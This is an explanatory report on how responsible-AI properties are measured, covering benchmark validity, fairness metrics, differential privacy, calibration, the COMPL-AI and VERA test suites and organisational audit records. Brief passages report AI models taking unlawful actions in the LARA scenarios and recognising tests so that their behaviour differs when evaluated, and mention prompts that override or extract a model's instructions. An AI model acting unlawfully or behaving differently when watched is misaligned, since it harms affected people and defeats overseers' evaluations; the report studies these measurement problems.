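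Wallach and colleagues observe that computer scientists often go straight from a broad concept to a measuring instrument without writing down a definition. The definition then exists only in the code or the test questions, where people without technical training can hardly dispute it. Two projects try to make stating the definition routine, so that others can see it and object if it is a bad one. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) introduces a structured "concept spec" and a worksheet for checking it. *ASSERT* (2026), a procedure for audits, requires auditors to declare the concept, the population and the instruments before they interpret a result.

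For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two experts coded the same papers, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

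Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity by comparing the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other. Correlations between benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, were often weak. This does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, because "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

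Desai and colleagues' finding about BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, is more troubling. One of its questions mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, and asks which is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that merely reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models. A company could therefore announce progress on fairness when its model has mainly become better at reasoning.

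### How a definition changes the result

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts of five safety benchmarks from their scoring methods and tested every combination. They scored the same answers from 13 open-source models with each method, so any difference between scores came from the scoring. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own method rated about 97 per cent of the answers unsafe, while another benchmark's method rated 12 per cent of them unsafe. The stricter method counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while the more lenient one requires specific harmful details.

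The benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order on fraud, but their rankings differed most on privacy, where it is harder to say whether explaining how data leaks happen is education or assistance.

Requiring more consistency can have a similar effect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when four correct answers were required for each of the four variants, and all scored 100 per cent when one correct answer out of the 16 was enough.

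The gap is so large because one mistake can spoil many sets of four answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, for a single-try score of 83 per cent. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers, and only five of them avoid the mistake, so the score for getting all four correct is 33 per cent. Small differences between models grow in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict version.

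Kelly and colleagues call this consistency "reliability", but they are describing the model. A metric is reliable if the test would give the same scores again. Neither version of the score is the true one, since the choice between them depends on how the model is used. A person who reads every answer and can spot mistakes may care most about the single-try score, whereas a company that lets a model run thousands of steps unattended needs the strict one.

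The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed on during development, so the 86 per cent is not an error rate for everyday use. There is also no equivalent figure for people, who answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly but tried each question only once and never saw the variants.

Some metrics have mathematical faults, whatever definition of fairness they use. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) give examples in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, drawn from their earlier studies of fairness metrics for recommender systems, which suggest things such as jobs or articles to users. Some of the formulas divide by zero on certain inputs and give no score. Others cannot reach the ends of their scale. If 0 means perfectly fair and 1 completely unfair, a score of 0.5 looks middling, but it is a poor result if the formula can only produce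 values between 0.3 and 0.6. Certain metrics stay close to 0 whatever the system does, so even an unfair system looks fair.

The team corrected some of these formulas and drew up five questions for any new metric:

1. Which inputs make the calculation impossible?
2. What is the range, and how should people read it?
3. Which inputs produce the lowest and highest scores?
4. How much does the score move when the input changes?
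5. Does an existing metric already lead to the same conclusion?

The traceability metric from the invented audit has a problem with the first question because it is undefined for a month with no AI-assisted decisions. Rampisela and colleagues call their list a bare minimum, and it mostly concerns a metric's formula, so a metric could pass all five checks and still measure fairness poorly.

### What researchers have measured so far

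Rismani and colleagues looked at how much of the chain researchers have covered, from system part to harm. They collected 791 metrics from 257 papers and sorted them by 11 ethical principles. Fairness accounted for 46 per cent of the metrics, transparency for 21, privacy for 14 and trust for 11. These four principles made up about 90 per cent of the total, and the other seven, which include dignity, sustainability and responsibility, shared the rest.

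The metrics also assess the model (57.3 per cent) and its output (42.6 per cent) more often than users' interaction with the output (25.4 per cent) or the data (16.2 per cent). Some assess more than one of these parts. Few cover a whole system, and most of those that do measure energy use or emissions. Convenience probably explains much of this pattern, since a researcher can test a model at a desk but has to recruit people to study how they use it.

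Only 26.9 per cent of the metrics came with a stated threshold or other criterion for interpreting the result, and many of the criteria were vague. One was that good explanations should be "sparse", which leaves open how much detail is too much. Apart from a few metrics for energy and emissions, the papers did not discuss how to track a value over time, although harm can build up slowly.

The most serious gap is between measurements and harms. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measurement on one part of a system to a harm that users experienced. A metric for offensive language, for example, counts offensive words in a model's output but doesn't measure their effect on readers. The metrics may still be good warning signs, but when a developer reports a better score, there is usually no direct evidence that anybody is better off.

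The review's database search covered papers up to August 2023, and the collection closed in February 2024, so it largely misses recent work on generative AI. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, mostly from computing, where studies of people's experience are less common than in sociology or medicine. The team also had to interpret many papers to decide which hazard or harm a metric was about. Google funded the project and employs two of its authors, though the findings are unflattering to the industry.

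### Who can set a threshold

Thresholds are scarce partly because measurement alone cannot produce one. In an invented example, 160 employees are vulnerable to phishing. If the platform labels everyone who scores above 70 as high risk, it finds 140 of them and mislabels 60 other people. If the cut-off is 80, it finds 100 and mislabels 15. Better data would make these figures more exact, but would not show how many people an employer may mislabel to find one more who needs help. That depends on what a false label does to people and on who is affected.

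Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about disputes over how to define fairness. Critics called COMPAS unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. When the two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, a tool like COMPAS cannot be fair in both senses. Each side was defending a value, but they argued about statistics, which made it hard for defendants to take part.

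Practitioners often fall back on conventions. Rismani and colleagues mention the rule that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most advantaged group's. The invented limit of 1.25 for the phishing platform is the reciprocal of that figure. It looks respectable because the rule is familiar, but nobody has shown that a ratio for comparing selection rates is right for comparing mislabelling rates.

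Other industries have set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger precautions once a model can do certain things. Capability is only a proxy for risk, so the validity of these thresholds can be questioned like that of any other metric.

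A provider can help judge which error rates are achievable, but it should not set the threshold alone, because it gains from a lenient one while the errors harm other people. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risks. The survey was about severe risks from advanced models, and experts' opinions do not give anyone authority over the people affected, but the same reasoning applies to smaller systems. Proposals in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* include input from the public and panels that represent different interests.

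A public authority could not choose a value for every log and scoring tool, but it could set outer limits for serious harms and leave the rest to deployers, provided that they consult those affected and give reasons. For the phishing platform, the employer would agree on a cut-off with employees' representatives, using error rates from the provider. They should agree before anyone sees the results, since an organisation that knows its logs score 92 per cent will be tempted to find 90 per cent sufficient.

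Whoever sets the threshold also has to define the metric. Khan and Hadfield-Menell warn that when rules require an evaluation without specifying what counts as valid evidence, developers have a lot of freedom to choose the prompts, scoring method and threshold. In their experiment, the share of answers rated unsafe could be 97 per cent or 12 per cent, depending on the scoring method. If a regulator set a limit of 15 per cent but let companies choose the method, the same answers could pass or fail.

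## Technical measures: checks on data, models and outputs

Most principles have several established metrics, so a company can report one that its system passes and leave out another that it fails. This is a particular problem with fairness, because some fairness metrics conflict no matter how good the engineering is.

### Fairness

A fairness metric compares how a system's decisions, or its mistakes, fall on different groups of people. For a tool that flags people as high risk, the common metrics belong to three families:

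- Selection rate: the share of a group that the tool flags
- Error rates: the share of truly vulnerable people whom the tool misses, and the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags
- Predictive value: the share of flagged people who are truly vulnerable

In an invented example, the phishing platform assesses 1,000 office staff and 1,000 field staff. Of these, 300 office staff and 100 field staff are vulnerable. In both groups, the platform correctly flags 80 per cent of the vulnerable people and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

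| | Office staff | Field staff |
|---|---|---|
| Truly vulnerable | 300 | 100 |
| Vulnerable people with a flag | 240 | 80 |
| Other people with a flag | 70 | 90 |
| All flags | 310 | 170 |
| Selection rate | 31% | 17% |
| Predictive value | 77% | 47% |

The developer could truthfully report that the tool's error rates are the same in both groups. But office staff are almost twice as likely to be flagged, and more than half of the flags on field workers are wrong.

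The difference comes from the make-up of the groups. If a share *p* of a group is vulnerable, and the tool catches a share *t* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then:

predictive value = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Field staff include fewer vulnerable people to catch and more people to flag by mistake, so fewer of their flags are right.

Practitioners often check selection rates against the 80 per cent (or four-fifths) rule, which requires the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes to be at least 80 per cent of the other group's. To apply it, someone has to decide which outcome is favourable. If a flag is a benefit because it brings extra training, field staff are at a disadvantage. Their rate of 17 per cent is 0.55 times the office rate of 31 per cent, so the tool fails. If a flag is a burden because managers hold it against people, the favourable outcome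 is to have no flag. Office staff are then at a disadvantage, but their rate of 69 per cent is 0.83 times the field rate of 83 per cent, so the tool passes.

Both calculations use the same tool and data, so whoever codes the outcome decides the verdict. On the real platform, a high score can lead to both training and a bad reputation. An assessor should therefore report both ratios.

### Why the fairness metrics conflict

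Adjusting the tool to equalise one metric can make another unequal. To give field staff the same predictive value as office staff while still identifying 80 of the 100 vulnerable field staff, the tool could make only 23 false flags among them instead of 90. The false-flag rate would then be 2.6 per cent for field staff and 10 per cent for office staff, so the error rates would no longer be equal. To equalise the selection rates at 31 per cent, the tool would have to flag 310 field staff, at least 210 of them wrongly.

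The dispute over COMPAS arose from the same conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that several fairness criteria for such tools cannot all hold when the groups reoffend at different rates. The formula for predictive value implies that if two groups have the same *t* and *f* but different *p*, their predictive values must also differ, unless the tool makes no false flags.

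Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions, which for the phishing platform would be:

1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent are vulnerable, and likewise for every other score.
2. Balance for the negative class: people who are not vulnerable have the same average score in both groups.
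3. Balance for the positive class: vulnerable people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the two groups contain the same share of vulnerable people. The proof takes a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of people who are not vulnerable, and *y* the average score of those who are. Under the two balance conditions, *x* and *y* are the same for office and field staff. Under calibration, the scores in each group add up to the number of vulnerable people in it:

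700*x* + 300*y* = 300 (office staff)

900*x* + 100*y* = 100 (field staff)

The office equation gives *x* = 3/7 (1 − *y*), and the field equation gives *x* = 1/9 (1 − *y*). Both can be true only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so every vulnerable person scores 100 per cent and everyone else scores zero. If the two groups had the same share of vulnerable people, the equations would be equivalent and have other solutions.

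Allowing small differences between the groups does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups are almost alike. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so a panel of human experts would face the same conflict.

An employer therefore has to choose which mistake to reduce, and the choice should depend on what happens to people who are flagged. Missing vulnerable people is the worse mistake if a flag leads only to an hour of useful training, but false flags matter more if managers see them.

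The employer should also question the figures of 300 and 100. In practice nobody knows who is truly vulnerable, so an assessor would rely on a proxy such as clicks on simulated attacks. If the simulations imitate office email, they may miss the text messages that would deceive a field engineer, and the test itself would cause part of the measured difference between the groups.

### How an unfair system can pass

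A bad score can easily be calibrated. Suppose the platform can divide the office staff into 500 people with a 50 per cent risk and 500 with a 10 per cent risk, but the developer ignores this difference and gives all 1,000 a score of 30 per cent. The score is calibrated because 300 of the 1,000 are vulnerable. But if the employer flags everyone above 25 per cent, it will flag the 500 low-risk people, who would not have been flagged if the two groups had been scored separately.

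*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that coarse scores of this kind can be used to discriminate deliberately. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) compares this to redlining, in which lenders judged applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored their individual finances. An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot detect the manipulation, and so also needs access to the model's inputs.

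A release gate is a program that calculates the agreed metrics for each group and blocks a new version of the model if any metric is outside its limit. The developer can also collect more data on field staff or set a separate cut-off for each group. Separate cut-offs can equalise one metric, but people with the same score then get different treatment, which needs its own justification.

### Privacy

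Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what a system publishes. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's record. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Differential privacy is measured by ε (epsilon), with lower values giving more privacy. At ε = 1, changing one person's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 8, the limit is about 2,981 times. Some versions allow the result's probability to exceed this limit by a small amount.

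Suppose the platform reports how many people in a team of ten clicked on a simulated attack, and the manager already knows what nine of them did. The exact total would reveal whether the tenth person clicked. The usual safeguard is to add random noise to the total, here drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. If the manager rounds the noisy total to the nearest whole number, they will get the true count about 39 per cent of the time at ε = 1 and 98 per cent at ε = 8.

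The inequality also limits what the manager can infer. A manager who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the tenth person clicked can become at most 73 per cent sure at ε = 1, and at most 99.97 per cent sure at ε = 8. A vendor could call either version "differentially private", so a buyer should ask for the value of ε.

The value of ε depends on how the procedure adds noise, so an assessor cannot determine it from a published report and has to examine the mathematics and the code. Testers can also try to recover personal data by attacking the system. A successful attack proves that the system leaks data, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak.

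A system can stay within a limit on ε and still reveal a lot, because the ε values add up when several reports draw on the same people's data. If the employer sets a limit of 1 per report and the platform publishes a report every month, the total can reach 8 after eight months. The limit should cover everything published about a person over a long period.

Differential privacy also cannot protect the vulnerability score from the people who read it, because a score that hardly changed with the employee's own data would be useless for deciding who needs training. The platform therefore needs access control too. Without it, a line manager could read every individual score even if the published team totals were well protected.

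Improving privacy can also weaken other principles. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness, and says that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs. Noise is one possible cause, because it makes results less accurate for small groups. An error of one or two people hardly affects a count of 240 but can badly distort a count of four.

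### Robustness and calibration

A robust system gives much the same output when its input changes in ways that should not matter. An engineer could test the phishing platform by changing employees' names or the date format in the email logs, running the model again and counting the people who move across the "high risk" cut-off:

flip rate = employees whose label changes / employees tested

If 40 of 2,000 people's labels change when an engineer alters the logs, the rate is 2 per cent. This average can hide a problem, since all 40 people might be field staff. Even a low rate covers only the changes the engineer thought of, and real logs may contain worse faults. A suitable safeguard is to convert all logs to one format and remove names before the model uses them.

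Calibration matters for accuracy as well as for fairness, because people need to know how far to trust a probability. The usual metric is expected calibration error, or ECE. An assessor sorts the predictions into bins with similar scores, finds the gap between prediction and reality in each bin, and averages the gaps according to the number of people in each:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |observed share in bin *b* − average prediction in bin *b*|

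Here *n*_b is the number of people in the bin and *N* is the total. Suppose the platform gives 1,500 employees a 10 per cent chance of being vulnerable, and 180 of them (12 per cent) are vulnerable. It gives the other 500 a 60 per cent chance, and 220 of them (44 per cent) are vulnerable. The gaps are 2 and 16 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 16 = 5.5 points. The ECE looks fairly small even though the high scores, which security staff will act on, are off by 16 points.

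The developer can recalibrate the model by using fresh data to correct its probabilities, for example from 60 to 44 per cent. The developer needs to repeat this when attackers change their methods.

A tool can have an ECE of zero without helping to identify who is vulnerable. In this workforce, 400 of the 2,000 people are vulnerable, so a tool that gives everyone a score of 20 per cent has an ECE of zero. The true rates are 30 per cent for office staff and 10 per cent for field staff, so calculating the ECE for each group reveals an error of 10 points in both. But a tool that gives every office worker 30 per cent and every field worker 10 per cent has an ECE of zero in both groups, although it cannot distinguish one office worker from another. An assessor should therefore also check how well the scores separate vulnerable people from the rest.

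### Explainability

An employee who wants to dispute a flag needs to know the real reason for it. Fidelity is a metric of how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. One common method is to explain a complex model with a simple rule, such as "flag people who answer executives within three minutes", and count how often the two agree:

fidelity = cases in which the rule and the model agree / cases tested

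In the fairness example, the platform flags 480 of 2,000 employees. The rule "flag nobody" agrees with the model in the other 1,520 cases, so its fidelity is 76 per cent, although it explains nothing. Even a rule with 95 per cent fidelity disagrees with the model in 100 cases. If all 100 are flagged employees, the explanation is wrong for 21 per cent of the people most likely to ask for one. Assessors should therefore calculate fidelity separately for flagged employees.

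A rule can also match a model's flags without describing what the model relies on. Executive assistants may reply to executives faster than most people do, so a rule about job titles could match the flags of a model that relies on reply times. A tester can check whether the model relies on reply times by changing them, keeping the job title the same, and seeing whether the flag changes.

A more thorough safeguard is to use a model that needs no separate explanation, such as a table that adds points for each risk factor. The platform can then show employees exactly where their points came from, although a simple model may be less accurate. Even a faithful explanation does little for employees who have nobody to complain to.

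### From the AI Act to benchmarks

These checks suit a tool with one task and a known group of users. A general-purpose language model may draft letters in one company and advise patients in another, so its developer cannot calculate error rates for every use. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI based COMPL-AI, their free test suite for language models, on the EU's AI Act. The suite is unofficial, so a good result does not prove that a model complies with the law.

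Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, collected the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, restated them as properties of language models that researchers already study, and grouped these properties under the Act's ethical principles. They then looked for benchmarks that test each property. The table gives some of the results.

| Principle | Technical requirement | Test |
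|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability | Exam questions with spelling errors, dialect or new wording |
| Technical robustness and safety | Cyberattack resilience | Prompts that try to override the model's instructions or extract hidden ones |
| Privacy and data governance | User privacy protection | A person's name, to see whether the model supplies the email address |
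| Transparency | Disclosure of AI presence | 74 yes-or-no questions to which the model must deny being human |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of discrimination | Judgements about people's income, to see whether they depend on sex |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content and toxicity | Openings of texts for the model to continue, with a program that rates the toxicity |

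Two of ALTAI's seven requirements have no counterpart among COMPL-AI's technical requirements. The Act mentions accountability but, unlike the other six principles, does not define it, so Guldimann and colleagues leave it out. They keep human agency and oversight as a principle but derive no technical requirement from it, because they see it as a matter for the whole system and for society. A model could therefore get full marks on COMPL-AI without any evidence that people can supervise it.

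The remaining five principles yield 18 technical requirements, 12 of which have benchmarks. The suite cannot test explainability, because no adequate tools exist for explaining what a language model writes. It also cannot test corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome), because the term has no clear technical definition and corrigibility depends heavily on the rest of the system. For environmental impact, the provider fills in a form about the hardware and time used in training. The other three requirements are documents: a general description of the model, a summary of its risks and a summary of its evaluations.

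Some of the 12 tests are only loosely related to their requirements. For interpretability, the suite uses ECE to compare a model's confidence in its answers with how often they are right. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that this misses parts of interpretability. A model can be right 80 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 80 per cent, even if nobody understands how it reaches its answers.

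### What the results show

In 2024, Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models and scored them from 0 to 1. GPT-4 Turbo had the best overall score, 0.84, while Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B had the lowest, 0.72. For diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, no model scored above 0.68.

Three of the 12 requirements did not distinguish between the models. Every model scored 1 on user privacy because the tests could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. Every model scored 0 on traceability because none had a built-in watermark to identify its text. The third requirement concerned the training data, which the researchers could not check because they had no access to it.

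The privacy test counts a failed attack as a success, which raises the overall scores. Mistral-7B scored 0.40 on technical robustness and safety but 0.99 on privacy and data governance, which combines the privacy test with one for passages copied from copyrighted books. Without the privacy and data governance score, its average falls from 0.72 to 0.66. When the suite launched, INSAIT acknowledged that copyright and user privacy remain difficult to benchmark.

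COMPL-AI can still reveal useful differences between models. When INSAIT later used it to test two small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, they ranked last for cybersecurity. They were better at avoiding toxic text than the Llama and Qwen models they were based on, but showed significantly more bias. A company that uses a modified model therefore cannot rely on test results for the original.

The COMPL-AI team is now replacing many of the tests, partly because some benchmarks have become too easy or their questions may have leaked into training data, according to the project's page (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*). Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable. In March 2026 the page listed 27 tests, nine of them for general capabilities and none for privacy, copyright or watermarks.

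The new list also keeps BBQ, the bias benchmark that partly measures reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives BBQ scores, collected in November 2025, of between 0.93 and 0.99 for models from six companies. These scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly distinguish the leading models any more.

The most recent scores on COMPL-AI's requirements come from VERA, a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas uses when it reviews language models. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models with its own selection of benchmarks. The dashboard combines the scores on four of the requirements into a "Trust Factor" out of 100.

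| Requirement | Weight | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber resilience | 35% | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Toxicity | 25% | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.596 |
| Privacy | 20% | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Robustness | 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **Trust Factor** | | **66.4** | **58.9** | **66.4** | **67.0** |

The privacy scores are identical because the program scans 230 artificial banking documents and never tests the model. The robustness scores are identical because the proper test needed data that the bank's set-up did not supply, so the dashboard used a simpler substitute. The two rows together add 34.6 points to every Trust Factor, more than half of each total. If we leave them out and rescale the other weights, Qwen's score falls from 58.9 to 40.6, just above 40, the boundary of the lowest band.

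Quériaux and colleagues disclose both constants, and the dashboard marks the substitute test in its detailed table, but a manager who looks only at the Trust Factor would not see that mark. The team also asked ten people to answer questions about an evaluation, first from the raw files and then with the dashboard. Correct answers rose from 27 to 42 out of 60, but on the question of how many benchmarks the evaluation had run, they fell from seven to three out of ten. Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the bank's compliance staff, for whom VERA was built, would do.

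VERA improves on COMPL-AI's environmental form by measuring the electricity that each evaluation uses, which was between 0.0134 and 0.0169 kilowatt-hours for these models. The measurement does not cover the electricity used in training or daily use.

### Gaps in the benchmarks

Popular benchmarks leave out some of the most serious risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned false or unsupported statements, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

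Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show compliance. But their six benchmarks do not represent all the testing companies do. For example, they left out SecureBio, although their survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic both used it.

Tests in which a model has to act can reveal faults that exam questions miss. SecurityBrief UK reports on LARA, a public platform that puts models into ten scenarios based on the GDPR and the AI Act, including psychological profiling and failures of human oversight. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, took an unlawful action in 46 per cent of cases, and the weakest did so in 93 per cent. The testers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so these figures do not measure how often models break the law in ordinary use. Recent models also often identify a scenario as a possible test, so their behaviour in it is a weaker guide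 to their behaviour in use.

### The objection from abstraction

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) criticises technical work on fairness for treating the model as if it were the whole system, and describes several traps that result. In the "framing trap", developers check the model's output but ignore what people do with it. In the "portability trap", they move a tool from a setting where it works to one where its assumptions no longer hold. In the "ripple effect trap", they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.

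The phishing platform could fall into all three. Its error rates may be equal across groups even if managers punish only the field staff it flags. A version developed for a bank may work badly at an energy company, where many people work outdoors. Employees who know that the platform scores them may stop reporting suspicious messages, which would make the data behind the scores worse. The same objection applies to COMPL-AI because it deliberately tests the model in isolation.

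Rismani and colleagues cite a distinction by Barocas and colleagues between evaluating a whole system, which reveals harm in use, and assessing its components, which can reveal where the harm comes from. Finding the source of a harm is a good reason to check the model, but only alongside checks on how people use it, which are much rarer.

Suppose field engineers at the invented company start losing promotions after it adopts the platform. A review of promotions would show the pattern but not the reason. Unequal error rates are not the cause, because the model's error rates are the same for office and field staff. The predictive values are more informative, because a manager who treats all flags alike will be wrong about 23 per cent of flagged office staff and 53 per cent of flagged field staff. The developer could display these figures beside each flag, but the employer would still have to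 stop managers from using the flags in promotion decisions.

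## Organisational measures and the evidence that they work

An employer can forbid managers to use phishing flags in promotion decisions, train them to follow the rule and give employees a way to appeal. Tests of the model cannot show whether any of this happens, because it happens in meetings, emails and personnel files. To check it, an assessor needs dated records of these measures being carried out, such as minutes, signatures and case files.

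### Existence, operation and effect

An assessor has to establish whether an arrangement exists, whether people carry it out, and whether it changes what happens to anyone. A signed and dated policy shows that the promotion rule exists. A sample of promotion files can show whether managers follow it, at least on paper, but a manager may keep the flag out of the file and still consider it. To find out whether the rule has an effect, someone has to compare the promotions of flagged and unflagged employees with similar records, with and without the rule.

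Auditors of accounts and computer systems make a similar distinction. They test a control's design by asking whether it exists and would do its job if people followed it, and its operating effectiveness by checking, usually on a sample of cases, whether people did follow it over a period. A rule that sends complaints about managers to those same managers exists, but it would fail the design test. A control can pass both tests and still leave employees no better off, because it deals with a minor problem and misses a serious one.

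Public checks of AI companies often establish only that a measure exists, not whether it works. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) studied the policies in which companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. They looked for written commitments and acknowledge that they could not judge how well the processes work. A company could promise an outside audit and then choose an auditor with too little expertise or independence. It could also break its promise. Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a document about a model's abilities and risks), although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results.

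The opposite error is also possible, because a company may do more than it writes down. For systems at an early stage, Bayerl and colleagues recommend labelling arrangements "preliminary" or "forward-looking" and checking them again once the system is in place. Without such a label, readers can easily mistake planned arrangements for ones already in use.

### An incident procedure on paper and in use

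In an invented example, the employer that uses the phishing platform adopts a procedure for incidents, such as a wrong score or a leak of someone's score to a line manager. Anyone can report an incident. A named team then has 48 hours to contain it, by correcting the score or closing the leak, and must record the cause. In the first year, staff report 24 incidents, and the team contains 18 within 48 hours.

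The procedure exists, and the team met its target in 75 per cent of cases. This figure is exact for the year because it covers every reported incident, but it is a rough guide to next year. If we treat the 24 incidents as a sample of how the team performs, the Wilson interval runs from 55 to 88 per cent.

An assessor should look at the six late cases before judging the team. They may be minor errors left over a weekend, or they may include every serious leak. The assessor should also look for incidents that nobody reported. If there were 16 of these, the team contained only 18 of 40 incidents in time, or 45 per cent. One way to find unreported incidents is to search the platform's access logs for line managers who opened individual scores and check whether each case has an incident file.

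The team can also improve its figure without helping anyone, by counting an automatic reply as containment or by starting the timer when somebody opens the file instead of when the report arrives. The employer therefore has to define in advance when timing starts and what counts as containment.

None of this shows an effect. Comparing the 18 incidents with the six late ones would not help much, because difficult incidents tend to take longer and may do more harm however fast the team works. A fall in the number of reports is also ambiguous, as it may mean that the platform has fewer faults or that employees have given up reporting them.

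The employer needs an outcome it can measure independently of the procedure. It could recheck a random sample of scores every month and record how long the wrong ones had been in use. It could also introduce the procedure at half its sites, chosen at random, and at the others six months later. If wrong scores stayed in use for less time at the first group of sites than at the others during those six months, the procedure would probably be the reason.

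One organisation may have too few incidents to show clearly whether a measure works. Suppose 9 of 24 incidents repeated an earlier fault last year, and 4 of 24 did this year. The share has fallen from 38 to 17 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 45 percentage points to a rise of about 4, so chance could explain the fall. Several employers would have to pool their records to find out.

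### Records and metrics for the main arrangements

*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) provides the most systematic list of records. It sorts accountability practices from 40 academic studies and 24 other documents into three kinds of metric. The 11 process metrics cover what an organisation does, such as training its staff. Resource metrics cover the laws, guidelines and tools it uses, and product metrics cover the resulting documents and system features. In the invented example, responding to incidents is the process, the software that tracks them is a resource, and the incident file is a product.

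Most entries in the catalogue are safeguards with a yes-or-no check, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge when they call the catalogue an initial step. An organisation with training certificates gets a yes for training, whether or not its staff learned anything. Measuring how a safeguard operates requires counts from the organisation's records, and the table suggests what to count for seven common arrangements.

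| Arrangement | Record | Metric of operation | Possible sign of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned roles | Job descriptions, contracts, a named owner for each system | Share of sampled faults that the named owner dealt with | Faults stay open for less time |
| Impact assessment | Dated assessment with a list of actions | Share of actions completed before launch | Fewer foreseeable harms after launch |
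| Training | Attendance list and test results | Share of staff in each role who pass a practical test | Trained managers misuse fewer scores than untrained ones |
| Incident handling | File with times, causes and repairs | Share of incidents contained within 48 hours | Wrong scores stay in use for less time |
| Appeals and complaints | Case file with the decision and reasons | Share of cases decided on time | More wrong decisions reversed |
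| Internal and external audit | Report with findings and deadlines | Share of findings repaired on time | Fewer faults in a later independent sample |
| Ethics board | Minutes, advice and management's reply | Share of eligible projects reviewed before launch | Fewer harms than in similar projects without a review |

AIOLIA's partners also had to state how to assess each of their measures, and some of the methods they gave are stronger than others. Checking for log archives shows only that the archives exist. Sampling safety decisions, or reading a mentoring scheme's case notes, shows whether a measure is operating. Asking junior engineers what they learned from their mentors comes closer to showing whether the scheme has an effect, although people don't always judge their own learning well.

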